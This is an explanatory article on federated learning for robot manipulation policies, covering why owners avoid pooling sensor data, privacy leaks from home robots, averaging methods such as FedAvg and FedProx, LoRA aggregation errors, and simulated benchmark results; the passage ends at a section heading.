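# Federated learning for robots: training a shared model without pooling sensor data, and what the shared updates reveal

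## Why would robot owners train together without pooling their data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, which a central computer combines into a new shared model. McMahan and colleagues introduced the term in 2016, mainly with phones in mind, and Google and Apple have since used the method for keyboards and speech recognition. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls the participants clients and the coordinating computer the server. In robotics, a client may be a single robot, a site such as a warehouse, or a whole company.

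Federated learning suits robots because few owners have enough recordings to train a good model alone, yet those recordings often show things the owners would rather not hand over.

### What a robot arm learns from

A robot's policy is the model that turns its observations into actions, such as the movements of an arm picking objects up from a table. The policies trained in *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) take recent camera images and a written instruction and output seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. The robot repeats this three to ten times a second. A policy that turns images and a written instruction into actions, usually after pretraining on large datasets, is called a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The policies in that work range from 35 million to 55 billion parameters, which are the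 adjustable numbers inside a model.

The training examples come from demonstrations. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the common method, teleoperation, in which a person uses controls to steer the arm through a task while a computer records the robot's state and the camera images. One recording yields many examples, each pairing the sensor readings at some moment with what the operator made the arm do next. In *FedVLA* (Miao, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an example consists of an image, an instruction, the robot's joint readings, and the sequence of actions. Because the images include the surroundings, a demonstration of picking up a mug in a kitchen also records the kitchen.

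The training loss measures how far the policy's actions are from the operator's. For example, a policy with one parameter, *w*, might move the gripper sideways by *w* times the distance *d* to the object. If the object is 10 cm away and *w* is 0.2, the policy moves the gripper 2 cm. If the operator moved it *a* = 3 cm, the squared-error loss is (2 − 3)² = 1.

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Here it has one entry, 2(*wd* − *a*)*d* = 2 × (−1) × 10 = −20, and the minus sign means that a larger *w* would lower the loss. Subtracting 0.001 times the gradient from *w* raises it to 0.22. The policy now moves the gripper 2.2 cm, and the loss falls to 0.64. Real training does the same for millions or billions of parameters at once, over batches of examples. The update a client returns to the server is either such a gradient or the total change in its parameters after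 many such steps. Since the formula includes both *d* and *a*, an update can still leak something about the recording used to compute it.

### Why one owner's demonstrations are rarely enough

Developers of language models could start from text that already existed. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable text, and notes that robotics has no comparable public stock. Robot data has to be made, and *ROBOFL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists what that takes: the hardware, an expert operator, repeated resets (such as putting the object back after every grasp), safety monitoring and several synchronised sensors. Operators also tend to work without any sense of touch, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of what they record is useful for training.

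Robot owners can get more training data by hiring more people to collect it. Zhou (2026) reported in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* that Chinese companies are doing this on a large scale with sensors and head-mounted cameras. Robot owners can also share data. Google DeepMind (2023) judged a sufficiently diverse dataset "too resource-intensive for any single lab" to collect, and built one with academic laboratories.

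Open X-Embodiment is the clearest example of the alternative to federated learning, in which everyone hands over their raw recordings. O'Neill and colleagues pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 research laboratories, containing more than a million robot trajectories from 22 types of robot. They then trained policies on the data from nine types of robot arm and compared them with policies trained on a single laboratory's data.

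Laboratories with little data gained a lot from the shared policy. On five small datasets, the 35-million-parameter version had a mean success rate 50% higher than that of the laboratories' own methods, and it beat those methods on four of the five. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, the same policy did worse than one trained only on that laboratory's data, with 73% against 92% on Google's robot and 27% against 40% on a smaller arm at Stanford. It was too small to absorb such varied data, and the 55-billion-parameter version reached 91% and 50% on those two tests.

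The most informative test used skills that were missing from the Google robot's own data but present in recordings of a different arm. Training on the pooled data raised the success rate on these skills from 27.3% to 75.8%. When O'Neill and colleagues removed the other arm's dataset from the pool, the rate fell to 42.8%, so much of the gain seems to have come from that arm's data. Pooling did not improve the robot's handling of unfamiliar objects and backgrounds (61% with pooling, 62% without).

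These policies are from 2023 and the percentages are out of date, but the pattern is still relevant to who would want to join a federation. Owners with few demonstrations have the most to gain from other people's, while owners with many have less to gain, may do worse if the shared model is too small, and have more valuable data to protect.

Open pooling was also easy to start because its contributors were research laboratories willing to publish their data. The central team had every recording, so it could pick one camera view per dataset, resize the images and convert the actions to a common form. Federated clients have to agree on these choices without seeing each other's data.

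### What the recordings show

Households have reason to hesitate before pooling their robots' data, because images from home robots have leaked. Between 2019 and 2022, volunteers ran development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum at home under an agreement that allowed the company to use text, video, images and audio from the tests for machine learning. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), iRobot passed images to outside firms whose contractors labelled the objects in them. Gig workers in Venezuela then shared at least 15 of the images in social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet and another of a minor.

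iRobot replied that the pictures came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. The agreements that testers showed to MIT Technology Review never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the images. No hacker was involved: the images leaked from the ordinary pipeline of centralised training, which means training on data gathered in one place.

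Keeping the images at home would have closed that route, but iRobot would then have had no one to label them. Teleoperated demonstrations are easier to keep local because the operator's movements serve as the labels.

Sending robot data through a maker's server is a risk even when nobody trains on the data. In February 2026, a software engineer who wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller found that DJI's servers gave him owner access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He could open live camera feeds, turn on microphones and compile floor plans. DroneXL (2026) reports that cleaning routes were also exposed, and traces the fault to a message system that let any authenticated device read the traffic of all the others.

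Home robot companies still collect data centrally. 1X, which makes the NEO humanoid, uses data from household tasks to improve the robot's underlying model unless the owner opts out, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. In San Francisco, the start-up Tau Robotics will clean a flat for $30 with a humanoid that a person controls. The robot's cameras record the interior and what the residents do, and residents cannot switch off the filming during cleaning, according to Antipov (2026), in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*.

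Industrial customers seem to have secured better terms. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the company's four-legged robot reports data such as hours of operation, distance walked, falls, and the number of waypoints in a map. Images, audio and detailed three-dimensional scans leave the robot only if the customer expressly chooses to send them, and customers with the Enterprise model can turn off even the basic reporting. A camera on a production line films workers as well as machines, and a recorded trajectory may contain every step of a proprietary procedure.

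The remaining argument is bandwidth, but it is weaker than it looks. *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026), a survey, lists bandwidth alongside privacy and organisational boundaries as an obstacle to central collection. Video takes a lot of bandwidth to send, but so do model updates. At four bytes per parameter, a full update takes 140 megabytes for a 35-million-parameter policy and 220 gigabytes for a 55-billion-parameter policy. The client sends that much in every round, which is one cycle of sending out the model, training it locally, returning updates and combining them. For large policies, federated learning saves bandwidth only if clients train and send a small part of the model, as in the system of Zhang and colleagues.

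### A few companies or thousands of homes

Avent and colleagues distinguish "cross-silo" learning, where the clients are organisations, from "cross-device" learning, where they are individual machines.

| | Organisations (cross-silo) | Individual devices (cross-device) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | typically 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Availability | almost always | a fraction at any one time |
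| Participation | may take part in every round | probably once per training task |
| Reliability | relatively reliable | at least 5% expected to drop out of a round |

The device column describes phones in 2019, and a robot vacuum cleaner on its charging dock is probably similar. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) also puts the usual number of organisations at no more than a hundred. Robot manipulation experiments are at the low end of that range. Zhang and colleagues divided six tasks for a real Franka arm among four clients and a server, reasoning that an institution typically owns the equipment and expertise for one family of tasks.

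Whom federated learning can protect depends on who the client is. If each vacuum is a client, the pictures of a home stay in the home. If the vacuum's manufacturer is the client, it has already collected the pictures from all its customers. Federated learning then keeps the pictures from other manufacturers, but gives residents no added privacy from the company that sold them the vacuum.

### Privacy, confidentiality and ownership

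"Privacy" in this literature often covers aims that belong to different people.

Recordings can affect the privacy of anyone who appears in them, including people who may not own the robot or have agreed to be recorded. In the Roomba case, Albert Fox Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected that one tester had to affirm consent for everyone in the house. Miao and colleagues write that household data can also reveal personal preferences and health conditions.

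The commercial information a company wants to keep confidential is often spread across many recordings. A competitor may care less about any single image from a factory than about which parts the robot arms handle, in what order and how fast. A technique that hides each recording's contribution can still expose that pattern.

Ownership concerns who may use the data and who profits from it. Zhang and colleagues call trajectories valuable institutional assets, which owners are reluctant to share because they cost so much to acquire. Federated learning lets an owner keep the only copy of its data, but the skill learned from that data passes into the shared model by design. A company that spent a year teaching its arms to insert connectors may find that every other client's arms can now do it too, even though nothing leaked. Owners can address this with contracts but not with encryption.

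Clients can also keep control of their data without storing it locally. Avent and colleagues include location in their definition of federated learning: "Each client's raw data is stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition, under which clients should control their data, the programs that may process it and how far those programs anonymise the results. In their newest system for Google's Android keyboard, phones encrypt and upload the training data itself. Only listed programs can decrypt it, inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that shields a computation from the machine's own operator and can prove which program it is running.

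In 2019, Avent and colleagues described sending raw examples to such hardware as "strongly dispreferred" to sending gradients, because a hardware failure would then expose much more. Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage worked on both that paper and the 2026 system. The reasons for the change were partly practical. Phones no longer have to compute gradients, which had limited the size of the model, and outsiders can inspect the programs that run on the server. The 2019 concern still applies, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known limitations. The robot systems of Miao and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues keep to the 2019 arrangement, in which recordings stay with the clients.

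### Who might try to learn the data

Avent and colleagues find that this arrangement improves privacy in practice, because an update contains no more information about a user than the raw data do, and typically much less. They also say that the basic scheme has no formal privacy guarantee. A client's protection depends on the adversary, and four kinds matter here.

- An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but examines every update that arrives. For a household this could be a curious employee of the robot's manufacturer, or an intruder who reads the server's traffic and changes nothing.
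- A malicious server also alters what it sends out, so that the updates reveal more. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) describes a version in which the server gives different parameters to different clients and draws inferences from the differences in what they return.
- Another client receives the shared model in each round it joins and can compare successive versions. It can also tamper with its own training. Among companies this client may well be a competitor, which makes it a more pressing concern than one vacuum cleaner among thousands.
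- A user of the finished model never takes part in training. Some users can only run the model, while others can extract its parameters from a device they own.

A defence against one of these may do nothing against the rest. Avent and colleagues describe a system with strong guarantees against a malicious analyst of the finished model but none against a malicious server. A system can also hide individual updates from the server and still leave private information exposed to whoever uses the finished policy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on large pretrained models, cites the observation that once a general policy has been tuned to one person, an outsider without access to updates or parameters may infer that person's preferences by running the policy and watching what the robot does.

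## How does federated learning combine experience from many robots?

Most federated systems combine experience by averaging the clients' updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) developed this method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), who built the open testbed DECENT-VLA, use the same method to train policies for low-cost robot arms at two and three sites.

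### One round, step by step

1. The server sends the current shared parameters, *w*ₜ, to the clients. With many phones it picks a random fraction of them each round, while a handful of robot sites can all take part every time.
2. Each client trains its copy of the model on its own recordings.
3. Each client sends back its update and the number of training examples behind it.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and changes the shared model accordingly.

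The aim is to find the parameters that centralised training would find. If client *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* examples, and *F*ₖ(*w*) is its average loss on them, the clients together try to minimise

*f*(*w*) = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *F*ₖ(*w*),

which is the average loss over everyone's examples.

In FedSGD, the simpler of the two basic schemes, each client computes a single gradient *g*ₖ of its own loss at *w*ₜ. The server then takes one step against the weighted average, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step:

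*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *g*ₖ.

For example, suppose one client has 300 examples and a gradient of −20, and another has 100 examples and a gradient of 4. The weighted average is 0.75 × (−20) + 0.25 × 4 = −14. With a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter of 0.2 becomes 0.214. If every client takes part and uses all its data, this update is identical to one step of centralised training on the pooled data.

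FedSGD needs a full exchange with the server for every step. In FedAvg, each client takes many steps of its own first, repeating *w* ← *w* − η∇*F*ₖ(*w*) on one batch after another until it has a local model *w*ₖ. The server then averages the local models:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ.

A client that makes *E* passes over its *n*ₖ examples in batches of *B* takes *En*ₖ/*B* local steps per round. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD.

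Sending fewer updates matters even more for robot policies, because they are much larger than the models of 2016. In one comparison by Duan and colleagues, each client trains for 100 rounds of 250 local steps. A full update for π0.5, an openly released VLA model, takes 7.24 gigabytes. On that schedule, sending an update after every step would require 25,000 uploads per client, or about 181 terabytes. FedAvg would require 100 uploads, or 724 gigabytes.

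In this system, each client sends the server only its sample count and the changes to the parameters it shares. Camera images, joint readings, instructions and recorded actions stay on the client. The sample count reveals how much data each client has. Averaging requires only the weighted sum of the updates, so in principle the server could compute the average without seeing any individual client's update.

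Whether averaging two neural networks gives a working network can depend on their starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. The average was much worse than either model when the two had started from different random parameters, but better than both on the full training set when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg gives all clients the same starting parameters in every round, and in federated fine-tuning the first round starts from a pretrained policy.

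### Client drift

Clients with different data move towards different solutions, even from a shared starting point. Suppose two sites share a one-parameter policy, where *w* is the height in centimetres at which the gripper closes. The first site handles flat objects, and its loss is *w*²/2, which is lowest at 0. The second handles taller objects, for which errors in height matter more, and its loss is 3(*w* − 4)²/2, which is lowest at 4. Both sites have the same amount of data.

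Pooled training minimises the sum of the two losses. The gradient of the sum is *w* + 3(*w* − 4), which is zero at *w* = 3. This compromise is closer to the second site's height because an error of the same size adds more to the loss there.

If each site instead trains until its loss stops falling, the first returns 0, the second returns 4, and the server's average is 2. The average pooled loss at this height is 4, compared with a minimum of 3. Further rounds do not help, since both sites start from 2 and return 0 and 4 again. The two finished models contain no information about how steep each site's loss was.

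Stopping earlier reduces the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the shared height settles at a point that depends on how long the sites train between exchanges:

| Local steps per round | Height at which the shared model settles |
|---|---|
| 1 (FedSGD) | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.39 |
| 50 | 2.01 |

At a height of 3 the two gradients are 3 and −3, so if each site takes a single step, the two steps cancel out. Over many steps, the second site moves up by about 1 and slows down as it nears its optimum, while the first can move down by as much as 3.

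In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this movement client drift and prove that it can slow FedAvg even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients. Smaller local steps reduce the drift but make training slower. In the gripper example, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 while keeping ten local steps changes the final height from 2.39 to 2.93, but each round then closes only 18% of the remaining gap, compared with 81% before.

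The problem also appears in ordinary least-squares regression, where Pathak and Wainwright (2020) proved in *FedSplit* that averaging after several local steps generally converges to a different solution from training on the pooled data. The exception is when the same parameters are best for every client. Pathak and Wainwright consider this unrealistic, and add that such clients would have little reason to train together.

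A policy with billions of parameters may come closer to the exception than a regression does, because it might fit every site's demonstrations at once. But training on different robot tasks still makes local models diverge. In *Co-VLA*, Li, Er and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of a small VLA model on one simulated task each and measured every copy's loss on the other nine tasks. Copies that fitted their own task well often had much higher losses on the others.

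FedAvg and FedProx can miss the lowest point of the pooled training loss and still estimate the underlying parameters with low error, as *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) shows in simulations with 25 clients. A small miss may not matter because the parameters at that lowest point are themselves only estimates from limited data.

### FedProx and FedAdam

FedProx changes what the clients do. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, add a penalty to each client's loss that grows with the distance from the shared model:

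*F*ₖ(*w*) + (μ/2)‖*w* − *w*ₜ‖².

μ sets the strength of the penalty, and with μ = 0 and ordinary local training, FedProx becomes FedAvg. If the two gripper sites fully minimise their penalised losses in every round, the shared height settles at 6(1 + μ)/(3 + 2μ), which is 2 without a penalty, 2.4 with μ = 1 and 2.87 with μ = 10. A strong penalty slows progress because it keeps the sites close to the shared model. With μ = 10, each round closes only 16% of the remaining gap to the final height.

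FedProx also lets clients do different amounts of local training. In standard FedAvg, the server often drops a client that doesn't finish in time. FedProx uses whatever the client has completed, which would suit a robot that has to leave its charger and go back to work. In the 2018 experiments, the two changes together raised test accuracy on very uneven data by an average of 22 percentage points over FedAvg. Pathak and Wainwright showed that FedProx can still settle at the wrong point, as it does in the gripper example at any fixed μ.

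FedAdam changes what the server does. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, start from the observation that the server can treat the clients' average change, Δₜ, as if it were a step suggested by a gradient. FedAvg simply adds Δₜ to the shared model. FedAdam first passes it through Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps two running averages for each parameter:

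*m*ₜ = β₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)Δₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)Δₜ²

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + η*m*ₜ/(√*v*ₜ + τ)

The first average, *m*, smooths the direction of the update over several rounds. The second, *v*, tracks the usual size of each parameter's changes, and dividing by its square root gives each parameter its own step size. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the influence of old rounds fades, and τ prevents division by very small numbers. A parameter that matters for only one site's task may change little when averaged across sites, and FedAdam can enlarge that change.

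*FDA-Opt* (2025) gives two reasons to run Adam on the server instead of on the clients: a single client often has too little data for reliable running averages, and many clients store nothing between rounds. The second reason applies more to phones than to companies, which can easily store the averages.

FedAdam does not eliminate client drift. At a height of 2, the fully trained gripper sites return changes of −2 and +2. These average to zero, so once the running average *m* has decayed to zero, no server optimiser will move the model. Reddi and colleagues acknowledge that careful learning rates can reduce the effect of differences between clients but not remove it. SCAFFOLD, Karimireddy and colleagues' method, corrects each local step using an estimate of how the client's gradient differs from the average, which requires clients to store information between rounds. On VLA models, Duan and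 colleagues found that neither FedProx nor FedAdam improved on FedAvg for the same number of rounds.

### Why averaging LoRA adapters goes wrong

To keep updates small, federated systems for large policies often train a LoRA adapter instead of the full model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each pretrained matrix *W*₀ frozen and learn only a correction to it, as the product of two thin matrices:

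*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*.

If *W*₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so the client trains 16,000 numbers. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from the pretrained model. For π0.5, LoRA reduces the update from 7.24 to 0.24 gigabytes.

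The obvious way to federate LoRA, averaging the *A* matrices and the *B* matrices separately, generally gives the wrong combined correction, because the product of two averages is not generally the average of the products. Suppose *B* and *A* are single numbers, and one client ends a round with the factors (1, 1) and another with (−1, −1). Both products are 1, so the clients have learned the same correction and the combined correction should also be 1. But the averaged factors are (0, 0), whose product is 0, so the correction is lost.

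Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, write out the general case for two clients. The server should compute ½(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂), but separate averaging gives

½(*B*₁ + *B*₂) × ½(*A*₁ + *A*₂) = ¼(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁).

The last two terms multiply one client's *B* by the other client's *A*, a combination that neither client trained. In the example, these two terms both equal −1 and cancel the useful terms.

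The flipped signs are one example of a more general problem. *FedRot-LoRA* (2026) points out that a client can rotate its two factors in opposite ways without changing their product, so the same correction has infinitely many factorisations. Clients start each round with the same factors, so a complete flip within one round is unlikely, but smaller differences also cause errors. For example, the factors (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have product 3, but their average, (2, 2), has product 4. Sun and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow with the number of local steps and the differences between datasets, which also worsen client drift. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error also compounds over rounds.

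The simplest remedy is to freeze *A* as well. All clients then use the same random *A*₀ and train only *B*, so the average of *B*₁*A*₀ and *B*₂*A*₀ is exactly the averaged *B* times *A*₀. This also halves the size of the update. But each row of the correction can then only be a combination of the rows of *A*₀. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that if the best correction lies outside that set, no amount of training can reach it.

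Other remedies keep both factors trainable but require more computation or communication. Li and colleagues describe two in *Co-VLA*. In FlexLoRA, the server multiplies each client's factors to get the full correction matrix, averages these matrices and factorises the result again, which takes heavy computation and introduces some approximation error. In FLoRA, the server stacks the clients' factors side by side, so the amount of data it sends out grows with the number of clients. FedEx-LoRA adds the averaging error back into the frozen weights, but *SeFoRA* (2026) notes that this increases both computation and communication. Aligning the clients' factors before averaging uses fewer resources, but *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) shows that the result is still not exact in general.

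### Learning from demonstrations and from rewards

Imitation learning fits the scheme without any changes, with *F*ₖ as the training loss on client *k*'s demonstrations.

What clients count as an example can affect how much weight each site gets. Duan and colleagues use a simulated benchmark with 1,693 demonstrations and 273,465 frames. If clients count each frame as an example, a site whose operator works at half speed gets twice the weight for the same number of demonstrations.

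In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and receives rewards, such as points for reaching a goal and penalties for collisions. Clients can share one of two kinds of model. A value function predicts how much reward will follow if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*. A common way to train one, Q-learning, reduces the squared difference between the prediction *Q*(*s*, *a*) and the target

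*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward the robot just received, *s*′ is the situation it is now in, the maximum is over its next actions *a*′, and γ is a discount on future rewards. If the prediction was 5, the reward is 1, the best next value is 6 and γ is 0.9, the target is 6.4 and the squared error is 1.96. The gradient of this error is what the client shares in FedSGD, while in FedAvg it takes many such steps first.

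The shared model can instead be a policy. Each client then computes a gradient that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. With either kind of model, the record of situations, actions and rewards stays on the robot.

In federated reinforcement learning, each new shared model changes how the robots behave, and so changes the data they collect in the next round. This complication doesn't arise when robots learn from fixed demonstrations. Differences between environments can also make the robots' models drift apart. For example, a robot in an empty corridor will learn to drive fast and straight, while one in a busy storeroom will learn to stop and turn.

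### The robot systems of 2019

In two early robot systems, the server ran the robots' models on its own inputs and trained a new model on their combined outputs, instead of averaging the models' parameters.

Liu, Wang and Liu (2019), in *Lifelong Federated Reinforcement Learning*, applied federated learning to robot navigation. A robot trained a neural network in one environment to score each possible action by expected reward, then uploaded the whole network. The server generated artificial sensor readings and recorded how the uploaded networks and the current shared network scored every possible action for each reading. It then combined the scores and trained a new shared network to reproduce the combined scores.

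Networks with clearer preferences got more weight. In one example, a network scores five actions 85, 85, 84, 83 and 86, and another scores them 20, 20, 100, 10 and 10. The first has almost no preference, while the second clearly favours the third action. The weighting formula uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread. It gives the second network more than 99.9% of the weight, although a strong preference can be wrong.

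The tests used a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner, which trained in four environments one after the other. The researchers then compared the final shared model with four models, each trained in a single environment, as starting points for learning in three new environments. Training from the shared model reached the target score fastest in two of the three, taking 2 hours 18 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes, compared with 2 hours 30 minutes and 5 hours 38 minutes for the best single-environment models. In the third, the shared model took 55 minutes and the best alternative took 33. A real robot also drove through an office using a policy that had started from the shared model, but this demonstration included no comparison. Because the robot trained in the environments in sequence, the experiment is mostly evidence that one robot can build on its own past learning, and weaker evidence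 about a fleet learning together.

In *Federated Imitation Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a similar method for simulated cars with different sensors. One car steered by colour images, another by depth images, and the third by images that label each pixel with the type of object it shows. Averaging the parameters would have made little sense because the cars' networks took different kinds of input.

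The server had its own collection of scenes, with all three kinds of image for each. It ran every uploaded network on the matching images and took the median steering angle as the correct answer for each scene. If five networks output −0.1, −0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the median is 0.4. The mean would be 0.18, a compromise between left and right that might steer the car into the obstacle. The server then trained one guide model per sensor type, and each car adapted the model for its own sensor.

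The car with colour images gained most. Its error rate in normal weather fell from 17.39% to 4.35%, while the car with labelled images stayed at 2.17%. The server's collection was much larger than any car's, and no experiment separated the benefit of the other cars' knowledge from that of the extra scenes.

Both systems can combine networks with different internal structures, which FedAvg cannot. But the server needs its own realistic inputs. It also has to run each robot's complete model separately, so hiding the individual models from it is much harder than with averaging. The title of an earlier version of *Federated Imitation Learning* (2019), from that September, described the framework as "privacy considered". The later version dropped the phrase and doesn't test what the uploaded models reveal.

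### Training without a server

A robot team may have no reliable connection to a server, or its designers may not want it to depend on one. *Flow-FL* (Majcherczyk, Srishankar and Pinciroli, 2020) replaces the server with a shared memory. Every robot keeps a copy and passes changes to its neighbours, which pass them on in turn.

A robot marks itself as ready in this memory once it has collected enough data. When enough robots are ready, they train for one pass over their data, write their new parameters to the memory and delete the examples. At the start of the next round, the participating robots read these parameters and average them themselves using FedAvg, weighted by sample count.

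The researchers tested this on recordings from simulated swarms of 15 and 60 robots, which learned to predict each other's movements. The model had only about 3,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes they give. Passing a policy with billions of parameters from robot to robot would take far more bandwidth.

Earlier serverless methods involved other trade-offs, according to Majcherczyk and colleagues. Some tolerate the loss of individual robots but learn more slowly. One learns about as fast as a server-based system but needs a fixed communication network, and another uses a blockchain, which requires more computation and storage.

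Removing the server also changes who can examine the updates. In *Flow-FL*, each robot's parameters spread through the whole swarm, so an intruder who takes over one robot can read the parameters that all the others have shared.

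## Does a federated robot policy match one trained on pooled data?

In simulation, a federated policy can match one trained on pooled data if both start from a strong pretrained model. On real robot arms, plain FedAvg has so far done clearly worse than centralised training. Most of the evidence comes from Duan and colleagues' experiments with DECENT-VLA, because the first benchmark in this area had no centralised policy to compare with.

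### FLAME

*FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025) presents the first benchmark for federated learning in robot manipulation. It has four simulated tasks: closing a box, sliding a block to a target, fitting a part onto a square peg, and scooping with a spatula. Each task has 420 versions of the scene, with different textures, colours, lighting and camera positions, and 100 demonstrations in each version, for a total of 168,000 demonstrations. In each task, 400 scenes served as clients, and the final test used ten scenes in which no client had trained.

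The policy was a small network trained from scratch on 64-by-64-pixel images. In each of 30 rounds, the server picked 20 clients at random, and each made 50 passes over its own data. At that rate, about a fifth of the clients never take part.

Bou Betran and colleagues compared FedAvg with three alternatives. FedAvgM carries part of each round's change into the next. FedOpt is the family of methods that includes FedAdam. Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest, to protect against clients that tamper with theirs.

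| Success rate | Close box | Slide block | Square peg | Spatula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| FedAvgM | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FedOpt | 70% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Krum | 86% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The peg and spatula tasks require precise handling of small objects. Without a centralised policy for comparison, the zeros could result from federated training or from a network too small for the job. On the box task, Krum did about as well as FedAvg while using only one of the 20 updates in each round, so averaging updates from many clients seems to have added little there.

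In further tests on the block task, FedAvg did better with more clients and with more demonstrations per client. It did best with 25 local passes per round. More passes made it worse, probably because each client's policy had begun to overfit to its own scene. The success rate varied a lot from one round to the next.

FLAME also shows why robot policies need to be tested by running them. On the box task, the policy trained with Krum predicted actions further from the expert's than the one trained with FedAvg (an error of 0.097 against 0.062), but it closed the box just as often.

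### Three pretrained policies on 40 simulated tasks

Duan and colleagues started from large pretrained policies instead. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies the layout of the objects, Object varies the objects themselves, Goal varies what the robot should do with them, and Long contains longer tasks. Each of the eight clients received 203 to 225 demonstrations covering five tasks, and the shared policy had to perform all 40 tasks.

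| Policy | Parameters | Federated (FedAvg) | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3.2 billion | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | 91.0% | 96.75% |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 75.25% | 90.0% |

GR00T's largest drop was on the long tasks, where it scored 79% with federated training and 94% with centralised training. SmolVLA's largest drop was on the Object suite, where it scored 70% with federated training and 97% with centralised training.

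Duan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the strength of each policy's pretraining. Averaging works as long as the clients' models stay close to their common starting point. π0.5 was pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and GR00T on thousands of hours of robot, simulated and human video data, so both needed only small changes to learn the new tasks. SmolVLA was pretrained on about 100 hours. Its clients' models had to change much more, each to fit its own five tasks, so the averaged model performed worse.

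The explanation fits what is known about client drift, but three policies are weak evidence for it. SmolVLA is also about seven times smaller than the others, and the GR00T clients trained only the part of the model that generates actions. Zhang and colleagues' results on another simulated benchmark provide some support. With 50 tasks and a pretrained policy of about three billion parameters, FedAvg reached 78.9% and centralised training 81.6%.

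Results from Li and colleagues suggest that weak pretraining need not lead to a large gap between federated and centralised training. They kept SmolVLA's vision-language backbone frozen, trained the rest of the model from scratch on LIBERO, and gave each of ten clients a single task. FedAvg averaged 80% over the four suites, compared with 85% for centralised training. The conditions were easier in some ways, since each suite had its own policy and the clients exchanged updates every 100 steps for 1,500 rounds. The clients together also processed 15 times as many training samples as the centralised run. More frequent averaging and more computation may therefore make up for some of the missing pretraining.

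### Is the π0.5 result really a tie?

The half-point lead of the federated π0.5 policy is too small to show a real difference. Duan and colleagues ran ten trials per task, or 400 in total, and chance can easily move a score of 97.5% by 1.5 points in either direction. They also tested a publicly released centralised π0.5 policy in their own simulator rather than training their own. Public scores for centralised π0.5 vary by about as much as the reported lead. A copy of the LeRobot software's documentation on Mintlify gives 97.5% for one version and 96.85% for the original developer's version.

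For each simulated result, Duan and colleagues also reported the best score from any round they evaluated. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes a policy look better than it is. If ten versions of a policy all had a true success rate of 95%, the highest of their ten 400-trial scores would average nearly 97%. The released π0.5 policy was a single finished model, so it didn't get this advantage. Bou Betran and colleagues avoided this bias in FLAME by choosing the best round on one set of scenes and reporting its score on another.

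A bias of one or two points could turn a small deficit into a tie, but it could not explain the much larger deficits of GR00T and SmolVLA, which might be slightly larger without it. The safest reading is that federated π0.5 comes within a few points of centralised π0.5 on a benchmark where both score close to the maximum.

### More elaborate averaging did not help

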